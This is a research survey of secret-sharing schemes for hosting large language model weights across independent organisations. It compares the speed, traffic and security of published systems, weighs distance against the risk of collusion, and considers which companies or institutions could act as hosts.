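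Layers also contain steps other than multiplication and addition, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose the numbers from 51 to 100 stand for negatives, so that 69 means −32, and an activation of 5 is split into 37 and 69. If each host applied the rule to its own share, the first would keep 37 and the second would replace 69 with 0, giving a total of 37 instead of 5. The hosts have to compute jointly whether the hidden number is negative, without either of them learning the answer, and this takes several exchanges.

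Language models use more complicated steps than this. One is softmax, which sets how much each earlier token counts towards the next one and requires a maximum, exponentials and a division. In *MPCache*, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured GPT-2, a small model, with 512 tokens of text. With both two and three parties, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another accounted for most of the time and traffic, and softmax accounted for most of that.

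The hosts can't do these exchanges at once, because each layer needs the previous layer's results and each token depends on the one before. Two *Prio* servers, by comparison, exchange only a few hundred bytes per report.

### Measured times and traffic

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for running models of this kind on hidden data. SIGMA, a system for two parties and a dealer, ran the largest conventional model among them in 2024, with 13 billion weights. Ordinary models had meanwhile passed a trillion weights.

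Das and colleagues excluded models that use only some of their weights for each token. In *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, Zhao and Fang (2026) ran a larger model of this type, Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion weights.

The table shows some of the best results for models with at least seven billion weights. The figures for SIGMA, BumbleBee and the three-server system come from Das and colleagues. All of these systems assume semi-honest parties.

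| System | Weights | Parties | Hardware or network | Time per token | Traffic per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024) | 7–13 billion | Two and a dealer | Graphics chips | 23–38 seconds, without preparation | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of one-time keys |
| Three-server system (2023) | 7 billion | Three | Local network, 20 gigabits a second | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| Zhao and Fang | 7 billion | Two and a dealer | Two A100 chips, linked at 10 GB a second | 194 seconds, including a 512-token prompt | 261 GB |
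| Zhao and Fang | About 47 billion | Two and a dealer | The same | 668 seconds, including a 512-token prompt | 985 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | Two | Ordinary processors | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |

These results can't be used to rank the systems because they measure different things. For example, Zhao and Fang's times include processing a long prompt, while the three-server figure is for a second token, after the servers had processed the prompt. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable.

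Even the three-server system would need almost 23 hours to generate a 500-token answer. It would transfer about a terabyte, which would cost $21 at Amazon's rate of $0.02 per gigabyte for a fast private link.

SIGMA looks much faster, but its dealer has to prepare new keys for every query and send them to the two parties. For a model with seven billion weights, the keys take up 255 GB, about 18 times the size of the model. An owner that acted as dealer would have to generate and send these keys from machines it trusted. If it had enough trusted machines to do that, it might do better to run the model on them.

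Researchers are steadily reducing the time and traffic required. Zhao and Fang noticed that extremely large activations tend to occur at particular tokens, such as full stops and line breaks. They put these tokens before every prompt, which confined most of the extreme values there. The parties could then use simpler approximations that work only for a narrow range of numbers. This reduced the time for the seven-billion-weight model from 429 to 194 seconds, and the traffic from 702 to 261 GB.

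Zeng and colleagues instead reduced the number of earlier tokens each new token has to take into account. In one model, they could discard almost 60% of the tokens in a long prompt while preserving output quality. Their method roughly halves the time per token and reduces traffic by a factor of three to eight. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made SIGMA's approach 1.24 to 1.5 times faster and its keys 20% to 24% smaller. These gains are useful, but Das and colleagues estimate that running a model with 70 billion weights this way would cost between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much as running it normally.

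Most of the systems are also arranged differently from what an owner with two outside hosts would need. In Zhao and Fang's system, the two parties are the user and the model's owner, so the owner runs one side of the computation itself. The three-server system is closer, because all three servers hold only shares of the weights.

But its security may be too weak. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four protect against malicious ones. A host that wanted the weights could send false values for months to see what they revealed, and a semi-honest security proof doesn't cover what the host would learn. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does protect against malicious parties, and its traffic grows only in proportion to the number of parties. It reportedly runs up to 18.9 times faster than earlier systems with similar protection.

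The heavy traffic also makes collusion harder for the owner to detect. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can limit how much data leaves them and investigate any large transfer. Two hosts computing on shares must constantly exchange huge amounts of data. For a model with seven billion weights, one host's additive share is 56 GB, about a fifth of what Zhao and Fang's two parties exchanged for a single token. A host could send its whole share to the other without noticeably increasing traffic.

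### Shortcuts that expose the weights

Some systems are much faster because they let one party see the activations in a shuffled order. A step that treats each number separately, such as replacing negatives with 0, works in any order, so one party can do it on readable numbers and the others can undo the shuffle afterwards. *PermLLM* (2024) takes only about three seconds per token with this method over a long-distance network.

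Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* that an attacker can use shuffled values to recover a close approximation of the weights with about $1 worth of queries. This would defeat the purpose of splitting the weights.

Computation is also much faster if the weights are public and only the question is secret. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol for two servers that protects the user's question even if one of them is malicious. It works with a model of 70 billion weights and is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, and the servers do no more work than they would running the model normally. It doesn't help an owner who wants to keep the weights secret, but it suggests that hiding them accounts for much of the slowdown.

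A simpler way to split a model is to give the first half of the layers to one host and the second half to the other. The hosts then communicate only once per token in each direction. *PipeAxes* (2026) divides an eight-billion-weight model between machines in this way, and only about 16 kilobytes per token cross the links. But each host can read all the weights in its own layers, so a dishonest host would already have half the model and would need to steal or retrain only the rest.

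### Distance against independence

Every exchange takes time, however little data it contains, so hosts that are close together can work much faster. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) estimated the effect for BERT-Base, a model with only 110 million weights. With one common method, processing 128 tokens took 5.2 seconds when a round trip (a message and its reply) took 0.02 milliseconds, as in a single data centre. It took 182 seconds when a round trip took 70 milliseconds, as it might between distant cities. Both links could carry 50 GB a second, so almost all of the difference was waiting time, equivalent to about 2,500 round trips.

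Better cryptography can reduce the number of exchanges, but some delay would remain even without any cryptography. *PipeAxes* gives figures for ordinary models that split the work of every layer across machines, which requires two exchanges per layer. If each exchange takes 30 milliseconds, the exchanges add 2.2 seconds per token for a model with 36 layers and 3.8 seconds for one with 64. *LRD-MPC* (2026) uses 35 milliseconds as the average delay between northern and southern cities in the United States.

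Solving this by putting both hosts in the same building, or renting both from the same cloud company, could give one landlord or cloud company access to both shares. ISRG's engineers tried to avoid that risk by using two clouds for the pandemic system. Huang and colleagues warn that non-collusion is difficult to guarantee when all the servers are in one place, and harder still when a single provider controls them, so they treat long-distance links as the normal case.

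Tests often rent all the servers from one company because it is more convenient. The proposed operators for the three-server system in the table were three different cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But for the test of the seven-billion-weight model, all three servers were rented from Alibaba, with a round trip of 0.15 milliseconds. This is a reasonable way to test software, but the 164 seconds per token doesn't include the delays that using three separate companies might add.

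The conflict is less severe if the hosts use different buildings in the same area. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel 50 km through optical fibre and back, so 2,500 round trips would take only 1.25 seconds. Two companies with their own staff and locks could operate that close together. But they would probably be under the same courts and government, so an owner worried about legal orders would gain little.

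Batching also reduces the slowdown from distance. The hosts can combine the messages for many questions and wait once for all of them. Huang and colleagues found that, with large batches, the same method was 1.3 to 5.6 times slower over a long distance than within a data centre, instead of 35 to 424 times slower. This helps the owner serve more users but doesn't give each of them a quick answer. For BERT-Base, a batch of 128 inputs would take more than seven minutes on the fast long-distance link.

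### What the answers give away

A language model has to give each user a precise answer, so its hosts can't rely on noise or minimum group sizes, as telemetry servers do. The answers also contain information about the model, so someone who collects enough of them can train another model to imitate it (distillation), even if both hosts are honest.

A copy made this way is usually worse than the original, and collecting the answers takes time and money. The owner can also limit how many questions each customer asks and look for suspicious patterns. But if the questions and answers are secret, nobody can see that a customer is asking thousands of similar exam questions to train a copy. The owner could receive and check all the questions before splitting them between the hosts. This would protect the model better, but users would have to let the owner read their questions, as they do with ordinary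 chatbots.

A host that refused to hand over its share might still buy access to the model through another company and imitate it without the other host's help.

### Who could be the second host?

ISRG and Mozilla can each run a Firefox aggregator cheaply, and World uses universities to hold iris shares, but neither case is a good guide to who could host a large model. A university could probably afford the seven chips needed to store a share of 70 billion weights, but seven chips could not serve many users. If the cryptography multiplied the work by only 100, far less than it does now, a service that normally needs 1,000 chips would need 100,000 in total.

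Few organisations have this much hardware. The main candidates are large cloud companies and other AI developers, and many of them have an interest in the model. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop their own models. Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

Rivalry helped in the Danish auction because one of the operators, the growers' association, represented the people whom collusion would hurt. If two of a model owner's competitors host its model, collusion hurts the owner, which is not an operator, and the competitors' rivalry with the owner gives them a motive to steal the model.

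Rivalry between the two hosts is more useful. Suppose the model is worth $500 million to each host, and each loses $200 million if the other gets it too. Swapping shares would leave each $300 million better off. If each would instead lose $700 million, both would refuse to swap. The model's owner can't easily know which case applies, and the answer may change whenever one of the hosts releases a new model of its own.

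The weights stay secret if just one host refuses to collude, so the safest choice for one of the hosts may be a company that already has a better model. The stolen weights would be worth little to that company and would help the other host catch up. But the company would gain customers if the owner's service failed, and it could interrupt the service at any time by switching off its machines. Its contract would need to make such an interruption expensive.

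An investor in the owner is the closest equivalent to the growers' association. Suppose a leak would reduce the owner's value by $20 billion. An investor with a 10% stake would lose $2 billion, which is more than the $500 million it could gain from the weights. With a 1% stake, it would lose only $200 million and might be tempted. The investor would also have to keep its stake for as long as it held its secret share.

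The owner could run one of the hosts itself, and nobody has a stronger reason to keep the weights secret. But in most of these protocols both sides do a similar amount of work, so the owner would need about as much hardware as the outside host. With that hardware, it could run the model by itself many times faster.

A government laboratory with a supercomputer might be another option. It wouldn't compete for customers, but its government might want the weights for military use and could order a private host in the same country to hand over the other share. Choosing a laboratory and a private host in different countries would make this harder, but would lengthen delays.

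### Proposals and trials

Researchers have suggested using separate companies for some time. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, by Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, describes Otak, a system for two cloud providers that don't collude, which uses a small amount of trusted hardware to reduce the overhead of the cryptography. Lv and colleagues intend their work for hosts in different parts of the world.

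Nillion's *Fission* describes a network in which some servers multiply shares and others, called evaluators, do the remaining steps on values that are shuffled but readable. Each evaluator receives only some of the shuffled values, which may make an attack like Li and colleagues' harder. An owner would still want evidence of that before trusting the network with valuable weights, and would need to know who ran the evaluators as well as the other servers.

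*SLIP* (2024) addresses the theft of weights more directly. It splits a model's weights between a secure, expensive machine and a cheaper one that an attacker might control, such as a customer's device. The part on the cheaper machine is supposed to be of little use alone. The owner can keep control of the secure machine, and so doesn't have to rely on two independent organisations not to collude.

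No published trial seems to have had independent organisations hold secret shares of a large language model's weights and use them to answer real users' questions. The experiments above measure how fast the protocols run on machines that the researchers rented or owned, so no operator had both a reason and a chance to steal the weights.
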